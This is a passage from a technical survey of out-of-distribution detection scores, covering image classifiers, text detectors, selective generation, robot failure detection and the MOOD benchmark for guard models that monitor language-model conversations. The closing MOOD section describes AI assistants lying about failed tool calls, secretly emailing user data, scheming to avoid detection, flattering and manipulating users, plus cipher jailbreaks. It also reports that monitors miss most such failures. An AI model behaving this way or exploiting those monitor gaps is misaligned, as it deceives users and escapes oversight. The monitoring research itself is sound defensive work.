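The opposite mistake is a confident prediction for an unusual image. When Li and colleagues built the car-and-truck classifier from their example, it labeled many dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as for real trucks. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, all the logit-based scores were close to chance at detecting pictures of striped textures. On average across 14 networks and three OOD collections, softmax confidence missed 66.5% of OOD images at the 95% threshold, and energy and two other logit-based scores each missed more than 60%.

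Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. They used a BART language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate on ordinary test data. At the 95% threshold, the logit-based scores missed 95.0% to 95.7% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, while random scores would miss 95%. For pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the miss rate is 82.6% to 88.4% in the paper's results table but above 92% in its text.

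The SNLI result is a less serious failure than it appears. SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's fine-tuning data, so the model may well be confident because it is right. The scores don't detect that the sentences come from another source, but a good classifier should still label them correctly.

### Larger models and outlier training

Larger networks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Softmax confidence missed 83.2% of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-18 and 56.2% with the giant DINOv2. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks and found that, for all 12, the best of six standard scores had a lower AUROC than the oracle. Much of the difference came from irrelevant directions.

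Li and colleagues also compared 54 networks and found that the AUROC of softmax confidence generally rose with ImageNet accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k did much better on ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy, but ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21k, so those networks had already learned the supposedly new classes. Broad pretraining therefore helps most with unusual inputs that resemble something in the pretraining data.

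Training on outliers has a similar limit. Li and colleagues added an "unseen" class, made up of pictures of cups and skyscrapers, to a network that distinguished keyboards from porcupines. The network then classified bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

Outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about outliers, improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits. It also reduced the network's accuracy on familiar objects in altered or differently sourced images by more than 10%. That loss would outweigh the better detection for someone who wants the network to classify blurry photographs correctly, not just flag them.

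Li and colleagues conclude that using classifiers trained only on in-distribution data to detect OOD inputs is "fundamentally flawed", and they call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how likely the input is under both the reference distribution and the other one. Without examples from the other distribution, any such method has to make an assumption about it, so their criticism applies to much more than classifiers.

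### Scores that measure text length

A high AUROC on text can come from a difference unrelated to content, such as length. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested four detectors on spam text messages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. The spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as the ordinary ones, and the jailbreaks 3.3 times as long as the ordinary prompts. A score that simply rose with length would therefore appear to detect both well.

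To control for length, Saghir sorted the texts into bins by token count and drew equal numbers of ordinary and unusual texts from each bin. The table shows AUROCs on Qwen3-0.6B before and after this matching.

| Detector | Jailbreaks, all texts | Jailbreaks, matched | Spam, all texts | Spam, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D²H | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.919 | 0.530 |
| CED-1C | 0.839 | 0.626 | 0.890 | 0.828 |
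| Input-TV | 0.300 | 0.533 | 0.528 | 0.805 |
| Trajectory distance | 0.765 | 0.850 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

Input-D²H combines how widely a text's token activations spread around their average with how far that average moves between layers. Almost all of its apparent ability to detect spam disappeared after matching texts by length. CED-1C, which combines a text's Mahalanobis distance with those of related reference texts, lost much less on spam. Input-TV, which tracks how much a text's distance from the reference set changes between layers, improved because length had obscured its signal.

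Matching also left only 30% of the texts in the spam comparison, because few ordinary messages are as long as typical spam. The matched AUROCs therefore apply to lengths that both groups share, not to spam in general.

Other researchers have run into the same length shortcut. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, to compare benchmark prompts with casual ones. The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters and the casual ones 113, so the researchers matched their lengths before training the main probe. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that when length affects both a score and the label it should predict, the AUROC shifts consistently in one direction, so a larger test set won't average the shift out.

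### Farther as a group, closer one by one

Even with lengths matched, some of Saghir's rankings were backward. The detector, the trajectory distance from the table, computes nine numbers, such as how sharply the activations' direction turns, to describe how a text's activations change from layer to layer. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance of these numbers from a reference set of 200 to 250 ordinary texts. For hate speech, the reference set was ordinary tweets and the OOD inputs were hateful tweets.

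On held-out tweets, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444, which means it tended to score hateful tweets as more ordinary than non-hateful ones. A linear classifier trained on labeled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers, so they contained some information about hatefulness, though not much. The pattern was the same for toxic messages to a chatbot, where the classifier reached 0.656 and the distance 0.457.

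An identity explains how this can happen. Let μ be the mean of the reference set and P the inverse of its covariance matrix, slightly adjusted to keep it stable. A group of inputs has its own mean ν and its own covariance matrix C. For each input z in the group, write

z − μ = (z − ν) + (ν − μ)

Put this into the squared distance (z − μ)ᵀP(z − μ), multiply out and average over the group. The cross terms vanish, because the average of z − ν is zero, which leaves

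average squared distance = (ν − μ)ᵀP(ν − μ) + tr(PC)

The first term is the squared distance from the reference mean to the group's center. The second, where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, measures how widely the group spreads around its center. A group with a farther center can therefore have a smaller average distance if its points are close enough together.

Suppose there is one feature, the reference mean is 0 and P = 1. Four ordinary inputs lie at −4, −2, 2 and 4, and four unusual ones lie at 1, 1, 3 and 3. The ordinary inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 10, so their average squared distance from the reference mean is 0² + 10 = 10. The unusual inputs have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, so theirs is only 2² + 1 = 5. Ranking the inputs by distance detects the unusual ones with an AUROC of 0.25, while ranking them by the feature's value, as a labeled classifier would,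 gives 0.625.

In all of Saghir's tasks, the unusual group's center was farther out than the ordinary group's. In the backward tasks, the unusual group was also more tightly clustered. The reason is unclear, but hateful tweets may resemble one another more than ordinary tweets do.

To test whether spread was responsible, Saghir scaled every unusual point's distance from its group's center by the same factor, so that both groups had the same spread. The centers and the ordinary points did not move. The table's middle columns show how the unusual group differs from the ordinary one in each term of the identity. Civil Comments is a collection of online comments rated for toxicity.

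| Unusual inputs | Center term | Spread term | AUROC | AUROC with equal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | +0.4 | −2.1 | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Toxic chatbot messages | +0.7 | −2.4 | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Toxic Civil Comments | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0.467 | 0.488 |
| Jailbreaks | +4.1 | −1.1 | 0.657 | 0.685 |
| Spam | +5.1 | +4.3 | 0.742 | 0.636 |

Equalizing the spread raised the AUROC for hate speech and toxic messages above 0.5, which supports the explanation. It lowered the AUROC for spam, where a wide spread had been helping the detector. For Civil Comments, the average squared distance of the toxic comments rose above that of the ordinary ones, but the AUROC stayed below 0.5. Similarly, in the numerical example, stretching the unusual group to a variance of 10 raises its average squared distance to 14, but the AUROC reaches only 0.5 because two of the group's points now lie far from the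 reference mean and two lie close to it.

The test explains the failure but doesn't fix it, since it needs labels for the unusual texts and may create activations that no real text would produce. Reversing the score wouldn't fix it either, because that would ruin spam and jailbreak detection. Normalizing the nine numbers to unit length, as Mahalanobis++ does with feature vectors, raised the AUROC on Civil Comments from 0.467 to 0.521, still within the margin of error of chance.

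It is unclear how common such reversals are. Saghir confirmed two on new data, in Civil Comments and in ironic tweets, where the AUROC was 0.435. But in ten other comparisons, the trajectory distance was better than chance in five and inconclusive in the rest. The held-out result for toxic chatbot messages was also within the margin of error of chance. The models had only 360 million to 4 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models behind current assistants. Still, the direction of the ranking matched across models in 19 of 20 comparisons on the same four tasks.

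A faulty benchmark can also produce a backward ranking. Balachandran got an AUROC of 0.326 when using memos as the OOD class in a collection of scanned documents. The model had trained on memos, and the reference set still contained them, so the detector correctly scored them as ordinary. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC was 0.911. Saghir's reversals look different because a labeled classifier separated the leaked memos perfectly, while Saghir's classifier separated hateful tweets from ordinary ones only moderately well.

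### What good benchmark results answer

Detectors still do well on many benchmarks. On Saghir's own data, the distance to the nearest neighbors in the last layer separated sports news from world news with an AUROC of 0.904, and it reached 0.921 on ROSTD, a set of requests to a digital assistant. Balachandran left each of four document classes out of training in turn, and the plain Mahalanobis distance detected the missing class with AUROCs between 0.862 and 0.937.

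These results rebut the broadest criticism, that the activations of unusual inputs usually overlap with ordinary ones. If they did, no detector could score this well. Even Li and colleagues' oracle partly supports this, since an irreducible error of a little over 5% means that the largest network's activations separate most new classes from the old ones. The overlap between cats and dogs is a real failure, but such overlap is most likely in networks trained on a few classes, or with classes that are hard to tell apart.

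Benchmarks measure performance only on OOD data that somebody chose, so their results don't resolve the objection about irrelevant directions. In Balachandran's corrected tests, a labeled classifier beat the best detector by 0.02 to 0.10 AUROC on most near-OOD data, but by 0.29 when the held-out class was messages about Macintosh hardware from a newsgroup collection.

Combining scores is one way to reduce the risk of choosing a bad one. *CORE* (2026) adds a confidence score to a score for the part of the feature vector that the classifier ignores. It reports the highest average AUROC, 0.849, over five combinations of model and dataset, and claims that every other family of detectors failed badly in at least one of them. Li and colleagues found less benefit from a simpler sum of softmax confidence and Mahalanobis distance, which helped detect textures on some networks but gave no clear advantage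 on ImageNet-OOD or iNaturalist. A combined score also can't detect a difference that neither of its component scores reflects.

A score that ranks one kind of unusual text correctly may rank another kind backward. The nearest-neighbor distance reached an AUROC of 0.921 on ROSTD but 0.302 on toxic chatbot messages, with the same language model and with text lengths matched in both tests. Both reference sets consisted of ordinary requests and messages, so they could not have shown which ranking was backward without labeled examples of the unusual ones.

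## Do the scores predict a model's mistakes?

An OOD score can rank every unusual input above every ordinary one and still predict the model's mistakes poorly. An input can be familiar or unusual, and the model can be right or wrong about it, which gives four cases. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images, 100 of which come from a different source than the reference set. The counts below are invented.

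| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | 810 | 90 |
| Unusual image | 60 | 40 |

A perfect OOD detector flags the 100 unusual images and nothing else, so its AUROC for detecting them is 1. But it catches only 40 of the classifier's 130 errors, because the other 90 are on familiar images. The classifier labeled the other 60 flagged images correctly. If the score's ranking is unrelated to the errors both within the unusual images and within the familiar ones, its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones is 0.62.

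The result depends on what the unusual images show. If all 100 showed classes absent from the training data, as in most OOD benchmarks, the detector would catch 100 of the 190 errors and flag no correct predictions.

### Errors as the target

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should grade detectors on the model's errors directly. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs it gets right:

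D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An input x is out-of-model-scope when the model's answer f(x) differs from the correct answer Ω(x). This depends on the model, because two networks trained on the same images make different errors, even though the same inputs are OOD for both.

Testing whether scores predict mistakes also avoids having to decide where "unusual" begins. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images step by step, and a ResNet's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. No step is an obvious boundary between ordinary and unusual images, but it is usually clear whether the network labeled an image correctly. The exceptions are images so degraded that people can't tell what they show.

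Their experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number images as reference sets, and paired each with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and three with adversarial images. They used two networks per pairing, for a total of 54 test cases.

They first used the known labels to simulate a perfect OOD detector and measured how many errors it caught. With new classes, it caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, and the share was lower for altered and adversarial images. It also flagged many altered and adversarial images that the model had classified correctly.

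The network makes 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary test images and 4,480 on the same images at the third brightness level. A perfect detector would flag every altered image and no ordinary ones. It would catch 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, or 88%, but 55% of the images it flagged would be correctly labeled.

The detector catches 88% of the errors only because half of the images are brightened. With just 100 brightened images among the 10,000 ordinary ones, it would catch about 45 of 675 errors, or 7%. When unusual inputs are rare, most of a model's errors may be on familiar ones.

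Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors: softmax confidence and energy, each with and without ReAct, which clips large activations before scoring; Mahalanobis distance; and Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose features fall outside the smallest box containing the training features. They tested every pair of detectors for a consistent difference across the 54 cases, once with OOD labels and once with error labels.

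Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out in the same way on OOD inputs. Clipping activations helped more clearly at finding errors than at finding OOD inputs. These results support the claim by Guérin and colleagues that ranking detectors on OOD inputs can't replace ranking them on errors. The results don't identify one best detector for errors. Five of the six detectors needed a threshold, which the researchers set to the best value for each test.

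Another suggestion is to leave training images that the network misclassifies out of the reference set, which defines what is normal. The usual practice includes them. The ResNet mislabeled 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Leaving out such images raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%. Its precision, the share of flags that were real errors, fell very slightly but consistently, staying at about 68%.

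They tried this only on a simple version of Outside-the-Box, which should benefit more than most detectors because one stray image can stretch a box. Removing 127 images from 50,000 would barely change a class mean or the distance to the 50th-nearest neighbor, so the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores would probably improve less.

Detecting unusual inputs can still be useful when the classifier gets them right, because its error rate on them may be unknown. A hospital that has measured a 6% error rate on scans from its own machine can plan for those errors. It has no such estimate for scans from a machine it has never tested, even if the classifier does well on them. If a detector is graded only on errors, a mistake on a familiar scan counts the same as one on an unfamiliar scan.

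### Which score finds errors

Several benchmarks have compared scores on this task. In the main early one, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) measured the classifier's error rate on the inputs a detector accepts, averaged over all thresholds, so lower values are better.

Suppose a classifier labels four images and gets one wrong. If the detector ranks the wrong one as third most trustworthy, the error rate is 0 after accepting one or two images, 1/3 after three and 1/4 after all four, which averages 14.6%. If the detector ranks it last, the average is 6.3%. Unlike the AUROC, this average also improves when the classifier is more accurate. That matters when a detection method changes the training, because a method that lowers accuracy can raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect.

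The next table gives some of their results for a vision transformer, using the same average error rate. The maximum logit is the classifier's largest logit, which is close to the negative of the energy. They didn't test energy or nearest-neighbor distance. For new classes, every accepted OOD image counts as an error, and they excluded the classifier's errors on ordinary images.

| Reference set and test images | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
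|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary test images | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, altered images | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, new members of known categories | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Wildlife photographs, ordinary test images | 8.6% | 11.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100, new classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| House numbers, digits left out of training | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.4% |

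Softmax confidence did best whenever the image belonged to one of the classifier's classes. Mahalanobis distance did best in the two rows with new classes, but not on every dataset of new classes. When the transformer trained on CIFAR-100 received house numbers, Mahalanobis distance had an average error rate of 47.0% and softmax confidence had 45.6%. Across all their data, Jaeger and colleagues found that no published method beat softmax confidence over a realistic range of errors.

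The reason is probably that misclassified familiar images tend to lie between classes, not far from them. Suppose two equally common classes have one feature, with means of −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. An input at 0 is two standard deviations from both means, and an ideal classifier's confidence is 50%. An input at 5 is three standard deviations from the nearer mean, and the confidence is almost 100%. The input at 5 therefore looks more suspicious by distance, although the classifier is almost certainly right if the input belongs to either class. If it belongs to a third class, only the distance gives any warning.

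Rounding can also make softmax confidence look worse than it is. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1, so an input whose top logit leads the others by 20 gets the same score as one whose top logit leads by 30. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence separated the transformer's errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.949 in 64-bit arithmetic, 0.859 in 32-bit and 0.693 in 16-bit. Comparisons that compute a very confident network's softmax in 32 bits may therefore understate how well this baseline performs.

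Newer benchmarks agree that scores computed from the class probabilities are the best at finding ordinary errors. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found this on both convolutional networks and vision transformers. They tested errors on familiar images separately from OOD images, and compared OOD images only with familiar images that the classifier had labeled correctly, so flagging ordinary errors didn't affect a score's result on the OOD test.

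The best scores for detecting OOD images were different, and they depended on the network and on how unusual the images were. Mahalanobis++, which normalizes the features, beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional networks and 61% on the transformers. It was rarely among the best scores on these small datasets, but on ImageNet it ranked first in 34% of comparisons, more often than any other score.

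Results on medical images are less clear-cut. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one medical benchmark in which no score beat softmax confidence across all sources of error and another in which feature-based scores did better. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a medical comparison in which no single score dominated. *ShiftGuard* (2026) concludes from earlier comparisons of image classifiers that simple confidence scores are hard to beat once the classifier is well trained.

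### Two scores instead of one

If softmax confidence detects ordinary errors and distance detects some new classes, a system could use both. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested this on a mix of ordinary and OOD images. Their system accepts an answer only if an OOD score and the softmax confidence each pass a threshold. An accepted answer counts as an error if the label is wrong or the image is OOD.

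The table gives the average error rate on accepted answers for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence alone | 20.3% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Energy alone | 20.6% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| Mahalanobis alone | 34.0% | 46.5% | 25.2% | 9.9% |
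| Nearest neighbor alone | 22.1% | 34.7% | 26.1% | 10.3% |
| Softmax and energy | 19.8% | 34.2% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Softmax and Mahalanobis | 20.2% | 35.5% | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| Softmax and nearest neighbor | 19.7% | 33.5% | 22.9% | 7.9% |

Softmax confidence was the best of these four single scores in every column except far-OOD images on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, adding Mahalanobis distance to softmax confidence reduced the error rate by about a fifth on far-OOD images and about 6% on near-OOD images. Adding energy instead changed almost nothing, perhaps because energy and softmax confidence come from the same logits.

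These gains are somewhat overstated because, for each acceptance rate, Li, Sha and colleagues used the pair of thresholds that worked best on the test images. By this measure, the combination can't do worse than either score alone, since setting one threshold to accept every image gives the same results as using only the other score.

They also ran a fairer test of softmax confidence paired with ReAct. They chose the thresholds on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then applied them to CIFAR-100 with handwritten digits as the OOD data. They measured performance with the F1 score, here on a scale from 0 to 100, which balances the share of accepted answers that are correct against the share of CIFAR-100 images that the system accepts and labels correctly. Softmax confidence alone scored 24.4, ReAct alone 24.9, and the two together 26.0.

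The pair would have reached 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the digits. So the second score added about one point, while choosing thresholds on the wrong kind of OOD data lowered the result by about six.

### Summaries and translations

Generated text has no single correct label, so researchers ask whether a score predicts its quality. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied summarization of BBC articles and English-to-French translation in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. Hofmann and colleagues later used the same two tasks.

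They computed two relative Mahalanobis distances:

- The input distance uses the average of the encoder's last-layer vectors. One Gaussian describes the training articles, and the other describes web pages.
- The output distance uses the average of the last-layer vectors of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the output. One Gaussian describes the human-written summaries in the training data, and the other describes the model's own summaries of web pages.

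Fitting the second Gaussian to the model's own summaries means nobody has to write summaries of web pages. It also lets that Gaussian reflect the defects that appear when the model summarizes unfamiliar text.

Both distances detected unusual articles far better than perplexity. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the output distance had an AUROC of 0.958 and the input distance 0.828, while perplexity was worse than chance, as in the test by Hofmann and colleagues. One failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". This stock sentence probably has low perplexity because the model was trained on it many times, although it contains no information about the article.

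Three crowd workers rated the quality of each summary from 1 to 5, for 100 texts from each of four sources: BBC articles, CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit posts and chat conversations. For translation, an automatic metric called BLEURT replaced human ratings. Kendall's τ measures how well the ranking by score agrees with the ranking by quality. It is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table flips the signs so that a higher τ means better prediction of quality.

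| Score | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, all sources | Translations, ordinary only | Translations, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Input distance | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Perplexity and input distance | 0.186 | 0.358 | 0.321 | 0.361 |
| Perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

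Among BBC articles, the distances had almost no relation to summary quality. With all four sources together, the output distance predicted quality better than perplexity did, probably because it separates the sources and the model writes worse summaries for some sources than for others. The distance therefore helps detect unfamiliar articles, but it doesn't help much in finding the bad summaries of familiar ones.

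Perplexity has the opposite weakness. It predicts quality better on familiar text than on unfamiliar text, because training taught the model which continuations are probable there. Its correlation with quality (τ) fell to 0.068 on chat conversations alone. For both summaries and translations, perplexity predicted quality steadily less well as the distance score rose.

The two scores are therefore useful together. Because they have different scales, Ren and colleagues converted each score to a percentile rank and added the ranks. For example, an article with a perplexity higher than that of 40% of the articles and a distance higher than that of 95% gets a total of 135, while an article with ranks of 70 and 30 gets 100. A system that has to skip one of them should skip the first, although perplexity alone would lead it to skip the second. A linear regression trained on quality labels did about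 as well, so the sum, which needs no labels, is usually enough.

In selective generation, the system skips the inputs with the highest combined scores and writes an output for the rest. At almost every skipping rate, using the combined score gave the best average quality for the remaining outputs. In summarization, the system skipped Reddit posts and chats first and kept nearly all the news articles until it had skipped about 30% of the texts.

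In translation, the distance alone beat perplexity only when the system skipped more than 65% of the inputs. Few applications could skip that many inputs, so perplexity is the better single score for translation.

The best OOD detector was less suitable for selective generation. A classifier trained to separate BBC articles from web text detected CNN and Daily Mail articles from the input with an AUROC of 0.997, much better than the input distance. But it scored news from other publishers and chats similarly, while the relative distance placed that news between BBC articles and chats. Ren and colleagues suggest that the relative distance suits selective generation better because a system may want to summarize another publisher's news but skip a chat.

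These are fairly small models from 2022, and the human ratings cover only 400 summaries. Ren and colleagues expected the method to work with decoder-only models but didn't test it on them.

### False statements in generated text

A model can also make a false statement about an ordinary subject. If asked when a minor poet was born, it may invent a year, even though the question looks like thousands of others. The prompt's activations need not be unusual, so a score based on distance from ordinary prompts would probably miss the error.

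In their summarization experiment, Ren and colleagues also tested a separate model that checks factual consistency, meaning whether a summary follows from its article. On BBC articles, which were in-distribution, its τ with human ratings of the summaries was 0.337, compared with 0.053 for the output distance. But it was much worse than the output distance at detecting OOD articles, with an AUROC of 0.440 on CNN and Daily Mail articles.

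Recent methods for detecting hallucinations also use more than distance from ordinary text. The method in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, for example, needs answers already labeled right or wrong. These labels matter because a wrong answer can be close to many other wrong answers without being unusual.

### Robots that fail a task

Robots offer a clearer test because the robot either completes the task or doesn't. *VLA-FAIL* covers vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out the first few movements before the model plans again. The distance score is the largest Mahalanobis distance in the sequence, with the fine-tuning data as the reference set.

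These models produce movements by refining random noise, so their activations vary even when the robot sees the same scene. The detector therefore always computes the activations from the same noise sample. Keeping a separate mean and covariance matrix for each position also helped, since the model probably uses different features to plan one step ahead than to plan many steps ahead.

A second score, action consistency, doesn't use activations. Each new plan overlaps the unused part of the previous one, and the score measures how much the two differ there, relative to the robot's speed. The combined detector raises an alarm if either score passes its threshold, and it needs no examples of failure.

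The experiments used two models, X-VLA with 0.9 billion parameters and π0.5 with 3.6 billion. Each model attempted six real tasks, such as stacking blocks, about 80 times per task, and a large set of simulated tasks. The experiments score each detector by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when the detector catches more failures with fewer false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of attempts that fail. The table averages the results over tasks.

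| Tasks and model | Distance | Action consistency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, X-VLA | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Real, π0.5 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Simulated, X-VLA | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Simulated, π0.5 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The paper recommends the combined detector because it did well on nearly every task, while each score alone did poorly on some. But by these averages, action consistency alone was at least as good. The distance did better than action consistency on a long task with a drawer, at 0.69 against 0.62 for π0.5 and 0.90 against 0.83 for X-VLA. It also tended to do better when the robot repeated the same movement endlessly, a case where successive plans can agree with each other and still be wrong.

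The distance mainly helps by giving an earlier warning. The paper also measures how far into the attempt an alarm comes, averaged over a range of thresholds, with a missed failure counted as the full length. On the simulated tasks with X-VLA, this average was 18% of the attempt for the combined detector, 20% for the distance and 27% for action consistency. With π0.5, the combined detector was no earlier than action consistency, at 47% against 46%.

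The distance was also less stable than one would expect from the averages. On a kitchen task with π0.5, it scored 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.82 over three runs with different noise samples. It takes little time to compute, since the combined detector added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step.

Both scores miss mistakes such as stopping early or ignoring the instruction when the robot's activations look normal and its plans agree with one another. Conversely, a robot can finish its task in an unfamiliar scene.

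## Do the scores predict unsafe or changed behavior in language models?

A chat assistant can do something unsafe in fluent, factually correct prose, which is harder to notice than a robot dropping a block. People who monitor assistants want to know whether a high out-of-distribution (OOD) score also marks conversations in which the assistant causes harm or behaves differently than it did on trusted inputs. Researchers have added OOD scores to safety classifiers and looked for unusual internal processing behind ordinary-looking answers. The evidence so far comes from inputs and models that nobody optimized to defeat the score.

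### The MOOD benchmark

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, by Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, introduced MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark that tests guard models with and without an OOD detector. Guard models check conversations for harm.

Feng and colleagues trained these guard models on a restricted set, so that the known failures it leaves out could stand in for unforeseen ones. Newly discovered failures would have worked for this only briefly, since developers would probably train the next generation of models on them. The restricted set has 85,164 conversations, with prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. One language model wrote replies with a chosen level of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each reply was. That judgment determined whether the reply was labeled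 safe or unsafe.

The underlying models' pretraining text may still contain examples of the omitted failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little because models learn what counts as safe mostly in post-training.

The benchmark has seven sets of unsafe conversations. In four of them, the prompts are unlike those in the training set:

- **Jailbreaks:** The user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it with a simple letter cipher.
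- **Missing tools:** The assistant lies about the software functions it can call. In one example, it announces that it has created a playlist after the function returned an error.
- **Hidden tool use:** The assistant secretly makes extra function calls. In one example, it emails the user's data to someone else while checking whether 17 is prime.
- **Insecure code:** The assistant writes code with security holes.

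In the other three, the prompts are ordinary but the replies are not:

- **Scheming:** The assistant's written reasoning contains a harmful plan and a way to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** The assistant subtly pushes the user toward harmful actions.

An eighth set measures the cost of flagging everything unusual. It contains 500 safe conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili.

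Feng and colleagues also checked that the guard model's training data lacked the seven failures. A language model judge found the defining property in at least 92.8% of the conversations in each unsafe test set. In the training data, the judge found that property in at most 2.9% of conversations for six of the sets and in 7.8% for the controlling set. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to errors by the judge. The test and training conversations also overlap considerably in length and reading level, so text length, which inflated some of Saghir's results, is less likely to explain the results here.

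Every monitor uses a threshold that flags 1% of safe, in-distribution conversations, or about 22 of the 2,160 in the test set. Each monitor's grade is its recall, the share of unsafe conversations it flags at this threshold.

### Adding a distance to a safety classifier

The Mahalanobis detector in MOOD fits a single Gaussian to the trained guard model's activations on the safe training conversations. It takes these activations from the last hidden layer at the last token of each conversation. The conversation includes the assistant's reply, so the score can depend on both what the user asked and what the assistant did.

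Feng and colleagues combine the two scores by adding them:

combined score = guard score + λ · OOD score

The weight λ is needed because typical distances run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's logits are much smaller. Suppose the threshold is 2, λ is 0.05 and the guard model scores two conversations at −3 each, so both look safe. If their distances are 60 and 110, the combined scores are 0 and 2.5, and the monitor flags only the second.

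They chose the largest λ that didn't lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations. This choice uses no OOD data, so it avoids the tuning problem of the 2018 Mahalanobis detector.

How much the detector helped depended heavily on which activations it used. A guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, had an average recall of 38.8% without a detector. Adding the distance at the guard model's last token raised it to 44.8%. Feng and colleagues also tried taking the average or maximum of each activation over the tokens, and using the pretrained model instead of the trained guard model. The five other combinations reached only 39.3% to 40.6%.

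They suggest that the last token works best partly because the guard model's classifier reads its output there. But they compared the six combinations on the OOD test sets themselves, so the figure for the best one is probably a little too high.

### What the detectors added

The table shows recall for the Gemma 2 9B guard model. The perplexity scores come from a separate copy of the language model, fine-tuned to predict the safe training conversations.

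| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
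| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven OOD sets | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement from 39% to 45% with both detectors, a gain of 6 percentage points, but its text reports a gain of 7. The main results support the larger gain, since they show an increase from 38.8% to 45.7%. An appendix table lists 44.8% for the same combination, which may be the source of the abstract's 45%.

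Those averages include familiar kinds of unsafe conversations, which every guard model detects well. Recall is lower on the seven OOD sets alone, but it rises slightly more, from 31.3% to 39.2%. Even the best combination misses about six in ten of the unforeseen failures.

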